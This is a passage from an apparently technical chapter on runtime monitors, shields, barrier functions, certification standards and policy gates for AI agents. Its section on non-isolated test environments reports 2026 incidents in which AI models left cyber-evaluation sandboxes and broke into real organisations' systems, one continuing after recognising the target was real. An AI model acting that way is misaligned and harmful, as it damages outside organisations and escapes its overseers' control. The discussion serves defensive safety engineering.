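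If the monitor leaves the main controller in charge at one check, the backup can still take over at the next check in a state it can handle, whatever the main controller does in between. If the condition holds again at that next check, the same reasoning applies to the check after it. If not, the monitor switches to the backup, which keeps the system safe from then on. A system that satisfies the condition at the start therefore never breaks the rule.

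This argument does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. The trusted computing base consists of the monitor, the switch, the backup, the sensors that report x, and the physics model that engineers use to work out R(x) and S.

### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m, so one might set the monitor to switch at 40 m.

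That would be too late. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond. If the vehicle passes the 40 m mark just after a check, the main controller stays in charge for another 0.3 seconds, and in the worst case it accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout:

> distance covered before braking begins = 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.09 m
>
> speed when braking begins = 20 + 2 × 0.3 = 20.6 m/s
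>
> braking distance = 20.6² / (2 × 5) = 42.44 m
>
> total = 48.53 m

The monitor must therefore switch at about 48.5 m. With the threshold at 40 m, the vehicle could still be moving at 9.2 m/s when it reached the obstacle.

Sensor errors raise the threshold further. If the distance reading can be up to 2 m too high, the monitor has to switch at a reading of about 50.5 m. An error in the speed reading raises it more, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the true speed could be 1 m/s higher than the reading, the threshold would rise by another 4.5 m.

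The calculation also assumes dry brakes on a dry road. If the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² because the road is wet, it needs 59.1 m to stop in the worst case. A monitor that switched at 48.5 m would have followed its rule, but the vehicle could still hit the obstacle at 9.2 m/s. To cover rain, engineers must either use the wet-road figure all the time or give the monitor a reliable way to recognise a wet road.

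### Working out the safe set

The safe set is a short formula for one vehicle on a straight road, but it may be impossible to compute exactly for an aircraft with dozens of interacting variables. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches.

Engineers can compute a region of safe states in advance and have the monitor check whether the current state lies inside it. The check is fast, but the methods for finding such regions scale badly and may find one much smaller than the true safe set. If so, the monitor switches to the backup in many situations where switching later would still have been safe.

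Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state. The future is infinite, so it simulates T seconds and accepts the state if two conditions hold:

The simulated path satisfies the constraints throughout the T seconds and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe forever.

Hobbs and colleagues call the small set a *backup set*. It could be standing still for a car, circling at a safe altitude for a fixed-wing aircraft, or staying in an orbit that never comes near another object for a spacecraft. This approach works better in a changing environment, since only the simulation's inputs change. But the forecast becomes less accurate as T grows, and a simulation that checks the path at separate moments can miss a brief violation between them.

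*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes existing methods as either computing reachable states at runtime, which takes a lot of computation, or storing fixed regions, which takes little but is overcautious. This choice still limits what small onboard computers can do. Some systems try to verify a sequence of commands at runtime and fall back on a stored safe manoeuvre if time runs out.

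After the backup takes over, the monitor must also determine when to return control to the main controller. If it did so immediately and the main controller still steered towards the obstacle, the backup would take over again, and control could switch rapidly back and forth. Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if either one alone would keep it stable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in control for a *dwell time*, long enough for the system to settle.

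### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. This is a dangerous way to train a robot, which may fall down the stairs many times before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, presented an algorithm that builds a monitor, called a *shield*, from a rule in temporal logic and a model of the surroundings. The shield corrects actions that could lead to a violation of the rule, both during training and afterward.

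Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of battery away from its charger. In each step, standing still uses one unit of charge, and moving uses one or two units, with no way to predict which. An algorithm can build the shield as follows.

1. It marks every state in which the battery is empty away from the charger.
2. It marks every state in which each available action could break the rule or lead to a marked state.
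3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to mark.

A robot one step from the charger with one unit left is not yet in breach, but the algorithm marks this state because a move might need two units and waiting would empty the battery. It also marks the state in which the robot is two steps away with three units, because a move towards the charger could lead to the state just marked and waiting would only drain the battery further. When the algorithm finishes, the unmarked states are those in which a robot k steps away has at least 2k units.

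The shield then forbids any action that could lead to a marked state. For example, a robot two steps from the charger with five units may move closer or wait, but not move away, because it would then be three steps away with at most four units.

Like Simplex, a shield requires no knowledge of how the learner works. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario and learned better in most. But a shield needs a model of when each action is unsafe, which Alshiekh and colleagues regard as its main drawback. If a move on a cold day uses three units instead of the two in the model, the shield will let the robot wait two steps away until it has four units left, although it may need six to get back.

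In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement. Their model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value, and their shield keeps the probability of satisfying the rule above a chosen threshold even for the worst values in the ranges. They prove that the shield allows exactly the strategies that are safe in this sense. The ranges can be estimated from recorded runs with the same kind of "probably approximately correct" guarantee as in ProbGuard, so an unrepresentative sample can, in rare cases, leave the true probability outside its range.

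Even ranges require a list of possible states and transitions. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the environments of language model agents inherently violate the assumption that the dynamics are known. A warehouse has a limited number of positions and battery levels, but nobody can list all the ways a supplier might respond to the office assistant's email.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and a filter corrects the controller's commands to limit how fast h falls.

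In a common model, which *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) also uses, the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes what the system does by itself and g describes the effect of the command. The filter permits a command only if:

> ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it, so the system cannot leave the safe set. Among the permitted commands, the filter selects the one closest to the main controller's command.

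For the vehicle, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the acceleration. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, so we can take h = d − v²/10. If α(h) is simply h per second, the inequality becomes:

> −v − va/5 ≥ −h, and therefore a ≤ 5h/v − 5

At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
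| 68 m | 28 | 2 m/s², the most the vehicle can do |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |

The filter starts to restrict the main controller at 68 m, well before the Simplex monitor would act, but at first it only prevents hard acceleration. If α rises twice as steeply, the restriction begins at 54 m and tightens faster.

These figures assume that the filter acts continuously and the brakes respond at once, so a real system would need the margin for delay calculated above. The inequality also assumes that f and g are accurate. At h = 0, full braking is just enough to stop h from falling. If the brakes deliver less than the model predicts, h becomes negative, and from then on the inequality requires more braking than the vehicle can produce. Engineers can build the wet-road figure into h by using v²/8 instead of v²/10, which makes the filter intervene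 earlier on dry roads as well.

### A recovery over Arizona

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on its F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. The pilot is the main controller, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors the flight path. If it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity and over 400 knots. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third order and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

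At its average speed in that descent, the aircraft would cover 3,000 feet in about three seconds. The warnings worked as designed, but the pilot could not hear them, so the aircraft would have crashed without a backup controller.

A single rescue is strong evidence that the takeover can work in the conditions that engineers built it for. It is little evidence of how often the system misses a collision or interrupts a pilot who had the aircraft under control. Estimating those rates would require the total flying hours and a record of every takeover. The rescue is also only indirect evidence about neural networks. The Simplex argument applies equally to all main controllers, but a learned controller may get into dangerous states that pilots rarely enter, and the backup has to have been verified in those states too.

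### Where the burden of proof falls

For commercial aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that regulators call "extremely improbable". Flight tests alone cannot establish such a rate, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure.

Regulators have therefore relied on evidence about how engineers develop software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (2026) explains that developers must trace each software function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the function meets it. Developers cannot trace a trained model's behaviour this way, because no engineer wrote the numbers that determine it.

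Run-time assurance shifts much of the burden of proving safety from the main controller to the monitor and backup. Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such command in a million. The whole system then fails about once in a billion flight hours. Tests can plausibly confirm the first figure, and engineers can support the second with conventional methods because the monitor and backup are simple. Hobbs and colleagues add that verifying the monitor and backup doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and needn't be repeated when that controller changes. They also caution that the main controller still needs some level of assurance.

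The design has its own aviation standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions, including off-the-shelf products not developed to traditional aerospace standards. According to the scope published in AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* entry, the components of the run-time assurance system must meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. In aviation these levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote about the standard's revision when its title still referred only to unmanned aircraft, whereas the 2021 title covers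 aircraft systems in general.

### Standards for the learned component

The rules for the learned component are still unfinished. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have had a joint committee on the subject since 2019. Their draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers models that developers train offline on labelled examples and that do not change in service. It applies only up to level C, so developers cannot use it for a model whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

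A monitor and backup could help here, because a safety assessment may assign a lower level to a controller if they contain its errors. The shielded learners described above would still not qualify, because the draft does not cover reinforcement learning. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming at that time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

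The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, that comments closed in March, and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. For automation with little or no human intervention, there is only a concept paper so far. EASA (2026) opened it for comment in June, and it also discusses reinforcement learning.

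In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA accepts the principle behind run-time assurance in at least one related case. It suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. Similarly, a small checker that verifies an untrusted rewriter's output removes the rewriter from the trusted computing base.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. According to Airways Magazine, the roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that traditional design assurance cannot establish the safety of machine-learning systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety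 Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

### Needless takeovers

Every margin that makes a monitor safer also makes it intervene unnecessarily more often. Suppose the vehicle's main controller is set to brake at 4.5 m/s², starting 45 m from the obstacle. The vehicle would stop in time, but the monitor takes over at 48.5 m because it allows for the possibility that the controller accelerates instead.

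A monitor can wait longer before switching to the backup controller if it has access to the main controller's next command. If that command will hold the speed constant for the next 0.3 seconds, the vehicle needs 46 m to stop instead of 48.5 m. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses this kind of prediction and switches if the proposed command would take the system out of the safe set by the next step. This works only if the machine carries out the command as predicted. Another design, Neural Simplex, gives the main controller information from the backup controller so that it can avoid takeovers.

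Needless takeovers are also a safety problem where people can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues include freedom from nuisance interventions among the properties of a run-time assurance system, and discuss the off switch as part of how the system interacts with people. A pilot whose aircraft keeps pulling up during deliberate low flying has a good reason to turn the system off, which removes its safety guarantee.

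### Shared errors and missing safe states

A monitor that uses the same camera as the main controller is probably worse at stopping dangerous commands caused by camera faults than those with other causes. The calculation that combined one failure in 1,000 hours with one in a million assumed that the monitor handles all dangerous commands equally well. Suppose the camera fails to show an obstacle once in 100,000 hours. The controller then drives towards the obstacle, while the monitor calculates that the vehicle is a safe distance from any obstacle and does not intervene. The system fails at least once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as intended, even though the monitor's code and the backup controller are perfect.

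A second copy of the camera and its software would not solve this problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that plain redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, which are common in learned components. It favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception, so that a learned system and a safety system cooperate in detecting obstacles. A radar is unlikely to miss an obstacle for the same reason as a camera, but heavy rain may affect both, so engineers still have to test how often they fail together.

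The other assumption is that a safe state exists and the backup can reach it. A stopped car may be safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. If another vehicle is coming towards the car, no stopping distance rules out a collision. An aircraft can circle only until it runs out of fuel, so the backup must also be able to land it.

Engineers often deal with such cases by restricting where the system may operate. Bensalem and colleagues describe a care robot, directed by a language model, that has to visit three rooms. Before it moves, a separate layer compares current conditions with those the robot is certified for. It blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is taking place there, and allows the robot into a poorly lit corridor only below a set speed. If conditions leave the certified range, the layer restricts the plan or asks a person to take over.

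A person can serve as the backup only if there is enough time to take over. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 100 m before the driver acts, twice the distance at which the monitor in the braking example had to switch. The monitor would have to alert the driver five seconds earlier, and the vehicle would still need another backup in case the driver did not respond.

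## Why a correctly enforced policy can still leave a system unsafe

A correct proof that a gate enforces a policy does not rule out harm. The policy may not match what the employer meant, or some harmful acts may not be events the gate can observe. The surroundings may also behave differently than the proof assumes, or other gates may interfere.

### When the formal policy does not say what was meant

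The employer writes rules in English, and someone has to translate them into a form that a gate can evaluate. Translating a long policy is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the original meaning. The faulty translations are often syntactically valid, so a syntax check does not catch them.

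Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a more careful procedure that produces rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions.

1. A program derives a schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. The schema lists the actions and data that a rule may mention.
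2. A language model reads the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the written policy, and proposes Cedar rules.
3. A "hard critic", made up of Cedar's own checking tools, looks for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The model gets up to three retries.
4. A "soft critic", which is another language model, compares the meaning of the rules with the original text.
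5. At runtime, an engine outside the model applies the accepted rules to each tool call. If the engine itself fails, it blocks the call.

Formal checking covers only the third step, although the preprint calls the results "formally verified policies". The soft critic judges whether a rule means what its author intended, but it can make mistakes, and Mondl and colleagues do not report its error rate.

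Mondl and colleagues tested the procedure on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues claim to cover substantially more of this policy but give no count. Their published files contain 39 prohibitions: 19 from the written policy and 20 from Hong and colleagues' tool software, which a language model transcribed into Cedar.

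According to a comment in the files, the policy has 56 points, and the 19 prohibitions address 17 of them, or 30%. Hong and colleagues coded 26% of the rules. A point may contain several rules, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they are not evidence of a large gain.

Some of the meaning was also lost in the points that the rules do address:

| Written policy | Cedar rule | What is lost |
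|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only what is needed | No request for more than 50 results | An agent can make many requests for 50 results each |
| After a tool error, stop, report it and propose safe next steps | No tool call while the last one has failed | The rule also blocks harmless lookups |
| The user must confirm an allergy review before a prescription | An earlier message must match a pattern with words such as "allergy" or "reviewed" | A message may match although nobody reviewed anything |
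| Do not help anyone re-identify patients | None | The whole requirement |

Four of the policy's eight sections have no rules. They cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and discusses clinical reasoning, and Cedar can block tool calls but not replies. Cedar also has no memory, so separate code, which belongs in the trusted computing base, has to work out facts about the session, such as whether the user has confirmed an action.

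Mondl and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs. The rules blocked 173 of 300 runs (58%) in which agents did ordinary tasks without guardrails, using a separate tool for each kind of request. Hong and colleagues had counted violations in 23%. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to broader coverage, but overblocking could explain much of it. Across three versions of the agent's tools, the agent tried to change a medical record in 259 ordinary runs, and the rules blocked 253 of them. The two rules that fired most often both require the user's confirmation, which the recordings may seldom contain. Approvals missing from the recordings also caused most of the false alarms in Kekatos and colleagues' replays.

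The preprint also states that the rules cannot block a run that makes no changes, but its own figures show that 94 of the 173 blocked runs made none. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do under the rules.

The best available remedy is to test the policy as well as the gate. Someone who did not write the rules can collect actions that should pass and actions that should not, then check whether the gate decides each one correctly. In *negative testing*, testers also break the implementation on purpose and check whether the verifier rejects it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did this with IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several servers in agreement. They changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program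 still passed verification because the specification did not require each request to take effect only once.

IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include that requirement. Users might still rely on the requirement being met. A payment system with the same omission could receive one request twice and pay a supplier 400 twice without violating its specification.

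### Harm that the gate cannot see, and harm that adds up

Suppose the assistant opens the salary file and copies the figures into a shared calendar entry, and the calendar service emails the change to everyone invited. The gate enforces the read-then-send rule on the email tool, but the assistant never called that tool. Tether's tracking of side effects would not detect this email either, because it leaves from the calendar provider's servers.

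Such gaps are easier to overlook when a policy allows everything it does not forbid. The Cedar files from the medical study start with such a rule, so a new tool would be subject only to the few prohibitions that apply to all tools. A safer default is to block every tool until someone has listed its effects. The employer would then classify a calendar change as a way of sending data, and the assistant could not make one after reading the salary file. This default prevents the leak but also blocks harmless calendar changes, and the list can become outdated when the provider adds a feature.

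Permitted actions can also add up to harm. Suppose a fraudster sends twelve invoices for 900 each, in the names of twelve suppliers with separate bank accounts. The transfer cap allows 1,000 a day to each recipient, so the assistant pays all twelve and the company loses 10,800 in a day. The whole trace complies with the cap because each recipient gets only 900.

The employer can add a rule that total payments to new recipients may not exceed 3,000 a day. This is also a safety property, and enforcing it needs only one more counter. The gate would allow three of the invoices and block the fourth, which would bring the total to 3,600. The loss would fall to 2,700, but on a day with several genuine new suppliers, somebody would have to approve the payments above the limit.

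Information is harder to add up than money. One email might mention that a customer lives in a certain village, another that she is a vet, and another that she was born in 1950. No single fact identifies her, but the three together probably do. To enforce the personal-data rule, the gate would have to check each email together with everything the same address has already received, and it would still miss facts the recipient learned elsewhere.

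Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees of current runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences, and they rank safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. An employer can write rules against the harmful combinations of steps it has thought of. To find others, it needs people who try to cause harm without breaking any rule. If they find none, that is little evidence that none exist, as Anderson's panel observed about tiger teams.

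### Where the bugs were in verified systems

A proof about a program also assumes things about the network, the disk and the tools that checked the proof. Fonseca and colleagues examined how such assumptions fail in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They reviewed the code and tested the systems for more than eight months, and found 16 bugs.

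| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A restarting server cannot open its saved data and assumes there is none |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports that a program has passed although the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A test checks a condition that is always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of them arose when code generated from a verified program ran out of memory, a limit the proof did not cover.

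Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is good evidence that verification works where it applies. They found 12 such bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, but they warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. They also explain that verified parts should fail less often because a programming error gets through only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error.

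The bug with the saved data would be dangerous in the assistant's gate. Suppose the gate stores the day's transfer totals in a file and restarts after a supplier has received 700. If the connecting code can't open the file and reports a total of zero, the gate will allow another 1,000. The proof of the gate's logic is still correct because it doesn't cover the code that supplied the wrong total.

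The remedy is to test the code where verified and unverified parts meet, which was a few hundred lines in these systems. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates system errors. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding those bugs, so the figure does not measure how well it would find new ones. They also recommend that verification tools report failure whenever anything unexpected happens.

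The study covers only three research prototypes, but the same kind of gap persists in commercial software. Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, has described bugs in implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. Its engineers conclude that an implementation is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results support it. Software guarantees also depend on assumptions about the hardware, such as the absence of processor faults and side channels.

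### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, false assumptions about the environment led to attacks on real organisations. When AI developers test how well their models can break into computers, they switch off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The test's safety then depends mainly on its isolation from the outside world.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The environment had no direct internet access, and the models could contact only an internal service for installing software packages. The isolation therefore depended on that service not giving the models access to anything else, but a previously unknown flaw in the service did.

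Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July. Here the false assumption was that the test machines had no internet connection. The models' instructions included this assumption, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, at three organisations in total. The two organisations it had contacted had not noticed the access.

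Irregular confirmed that internet access had been "unintentionally made available", CyberScoop reported. Models from Meta and OpenAI also reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it happened in January and Anthropic discovered it only in August.

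The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A tester can detect an open connection by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the models start. Anthropic lists such checks, along with closer monitoring of the runs, among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. But a check of known connections would not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's package service. To guard against unknown flaws, a developer needs a second, independent barrier and a monitor that watches outgoing traffic and can cut the connection. OpenAI responded with stricter controls on its infrastructure, which it expects to slow its research.

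The models' own judgement was not a reliable backup. In one of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model recognised that the target was real but continued. In another, the model suspected this but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In the remaining one, the newest of the three models eventually stopped by itself, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases do not establish a trend.

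### Gates that interfere with each other

Halting monitors combine safely because the program stops as soon as any one of them detects a violation. A gate on an agent blocks one call and lets the agent continue, so two gates that are each correct can still fail when combined.

Suppose the employer also requires the assistant to email the finance team before any transfer above 500. A new gate enforces this notice rule alongside the gate for the read-then-send rule.

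| Proposed action | Notice gate | Read-then-send gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the salary file | Allows it | Allows it and records the read | The file opens |
| Email the finance team | Allows it and records the notice | Blocks it | No email goes out |
| Transfer 800 to a supplier | Allows it because the record shows a notice | Allows it | The money leaves without notice |

Both gates correctly apply their rules to the events they have recorded, but the notice gate recorded an email that was never sent. Updating each gate's record only after the call has run, as the RATION monitor does with its totals, would fix this error, and the notice gate would then block the transfer. But the assistant could no longer make any large transfer in that session, because it could not send the required notice. The employer would have to relax one of the rules, for example by allowing notices with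 a fixed wording.

Gates that modify actions can also undo each other's changes. Suppose one gate removes personal data from outgoing emails, and another appends the earlier messages in the conversation. If the appending gate acts last, it may put the personal data back. The employer can prevent this by rerunning every check whenever a gate changes the email. Two gates could keep reversing each other's changes forever, so the system also needs a limit on reruns, after which it blocks the email.

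Two of the medical rules conflict when the user has not asked for urgency. One, from the written policy, forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. The other, transcribed from the tool software, forbids every priority except "stat", the medical term for "immediately". Together they forbid every priority the agent could enter, so it can only leave the field empty. A check for rules that no request can satisfy would not detect this conflict, because some requests still pass.

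Bensalem and colleagues propose a general method for combining monitors in layers. Each layer has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The designer checks that each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumptions. In their design, one layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the policy, another checks whether current conditions are within the certified range, and another controls execution.

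They argue that safety requires at least these three layers because the necessary information arrives at three different times. The argument depends partly on how one counts, since they would treat a single component that checks at all three times as three layers. The contracts are useful however many layers there are. In Anthropic's tests, the supplier of the environment gave no guarantee to match the assumption that there was no internet access, and a written contract might have exposed this. A contract can still fail if it makes assumptions about what the assistant will propose, because blocking can change those proposals.

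### Whether a model of the world could close the gap

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious remedy, which is to include the outside world in the proof. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

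For the office assistant, the specification might be that the company has less than a 1% chance of losing more than 10,000 to invoice fraud in a year. This specification restricts consequences, whereas the assistant's current rules mostly restrict actions. Losses from the twelve fraudulent invoices would count towards the limit even if nobody had foreseen that trick.

The main objection is that nobody can build a good enough model of an open environment. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to the model rather than the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model precisely enough. Bensalem and colleagues hold that the possible failures of language model agents are open-ended, so designers cannot list them in advance. The assistant's world model would have to cover fraudsters who invent new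 methods, employees who believe them and suppliers who change their bank details for good reasons.

One reply is that the proposal guarantees safety only relative to a model, as a vehicle's braking calculation does. Another is that the model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of accurate. Suppose it allows suppliers to do anything. A proof that the assistant obeys the transfer cap still holds, because compliance depends only on the assistant's own payments. But in this model every supplier could be a fraudster, so the verifier could prove the limit on fraud only for an assistant that pays out very little.

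To prove something more useful, the engineers have to exclude some possibilities, and the model can be wrong about those. Suppose the assistant pays 2,000 invoices of 1,000 each in a year, and the model assumes that each one is fraudulent with a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. The company loses more than 10,000 only if at least 11 are fraudulent:

> at 1 fraudulent invoice in 1,000: probability of 11 or more = less than 1 in 100,000
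>
> at 1 fraudulent invoice in 100: probability of 11 or more = about 99%

A verifier could correctly certify the 1% limit under the assumed rate. If a fraudster then targeted the company and the rate rose tenfold, the company would almost certainly exceed the limit, even though the proof contained no error.

A monitor can check some of the model's assumptions while the system runs. Bensalem and colleagues' second layer checks assumptions about physical conditions, sensors, the time and place, permissions and social rules. If conditions leave the certified range, it restricts the plan or hands control to a person. This works for an assumption that the monitor can check in time, such as whether a corridor is well lit. The fraud rate is harder to check, because a company often discovers fraud only after the money has gone. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that keeping guarantees valid when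 conditions drift is an open problem.

Results from 2025 and 2026 favour the proposal in closed settings. Agent-C and Soteria gave exact guarantees for simulated shops and airlines, where a database holds most of the relevant facts. The shields built by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues work only where the possible states can be listed. The critics' objection still holds for open settings. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

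The employer can prove limits on what the assistant pays out, and these hold whatever the suppliers do. But the employer can only estimate how often next year's invoices will be fraudulent, and has to update that estimate as cases come to light. Better automated provers would reduce the effort of verification, and better translation would help with the specification, but neither would remove the need to estimate fraud.

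## What a certificate, standard or audit can claim

The office assistant's employer will eventually have to tell someone, perhaps a customer or an insurer, how safe the assistant is. The employer can support *assurance claims*, which are statements about a system together with their assumptions and the evidence for them. These are narrower than the claim that the assistant is safe, which no available evidence would support.

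### The form of an assurance claim

A complete claim specifies the policy, the events the mechanism can see, what it can do about them, and which programs or inputs it covers. The claim states soundness and transparency separately. It also lists the components that must be correct, the assumptions about the environment and any attacker, and the supporting evidence.

The table shows this form filled in for the assistant's five policies. It lists the strongest evidence the employer could hope to obtain, not evidence that already exists.

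| | Read-then-send rule | Transfer cap | Personal-data rule | Confirmation rule | Secret-file rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Confidential reads, emails | Transfers, with recipient, amount and date | Emails to unapproved addresses | Payments, confirmations | Directory listings |
| Intervention | Block the email | Block the transfer | Block the email | Block the payment | Remove the file from the listing |
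| Programs or inputs covered | Any agent, any input | Any agent, any input | Violating emails that resemble the calibration examples | Any agent, any input | Any agent that learns of files only from listings |
| Soundness | No email leaves after a confidential read | No recipient gets more than 1,000 a day | A violating email gets through with probability at most 5% | None, unless the gate blocks all payments | Replies do not depend on whether the file exists |
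| Transparency | Every permitted email leaves | Every permitted transfer goes through | None; the employer can only measure false blocks | None, if the gate blocks all payments | Agents that would ignore the file behave as before |
| Trusted parts | Gate, file labels, record of reads | Gate, stored totals, clock | Gate, calibration code, labels on the examples | Gate | Listing filter |
| Assumptions | No other way to send email | No other way to pay | Future violations are exchangeable with the examples; nobody alters what the judge reads | Payments take effect at once | No search result or email mentions the file |
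| Evidence | Proof about the gate's code | Proof about the gate's code | Threshold set from 99 real violations | Theorem that no gate can enforce the rule | Proof about the filter's code |
| What it justifies | "Never" | "Never" | "At most this often on average" | Neither | Neither in an ordinary office, where the assumption is false |

If the employer enforced the revised rule, which blocks new payments while a confirmation is overdue, it could claim that payments never violate that rule. The claim would have to name the revised rule, because "Our gate enforces payment confirmation" would suggest that every payment gets confirmed, which the gate cannot ensure.

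Even "never" means "never while the assumptions hold". If the proof about the transfer cap is correct, the assistant can exceed the cap only when an assumption or a trusted part fails, so:

> probability of a violation ≤ probability that some assumption or trusted part fails

Suppose the employer thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will connect a second payment tool this year and forget to route it through the gate. If nothing else can fail, the proof supports the claim that the chance of a violation this year is at most 2%. A weekly check of the assistant's tools might lower that figure, but a better proof would not.

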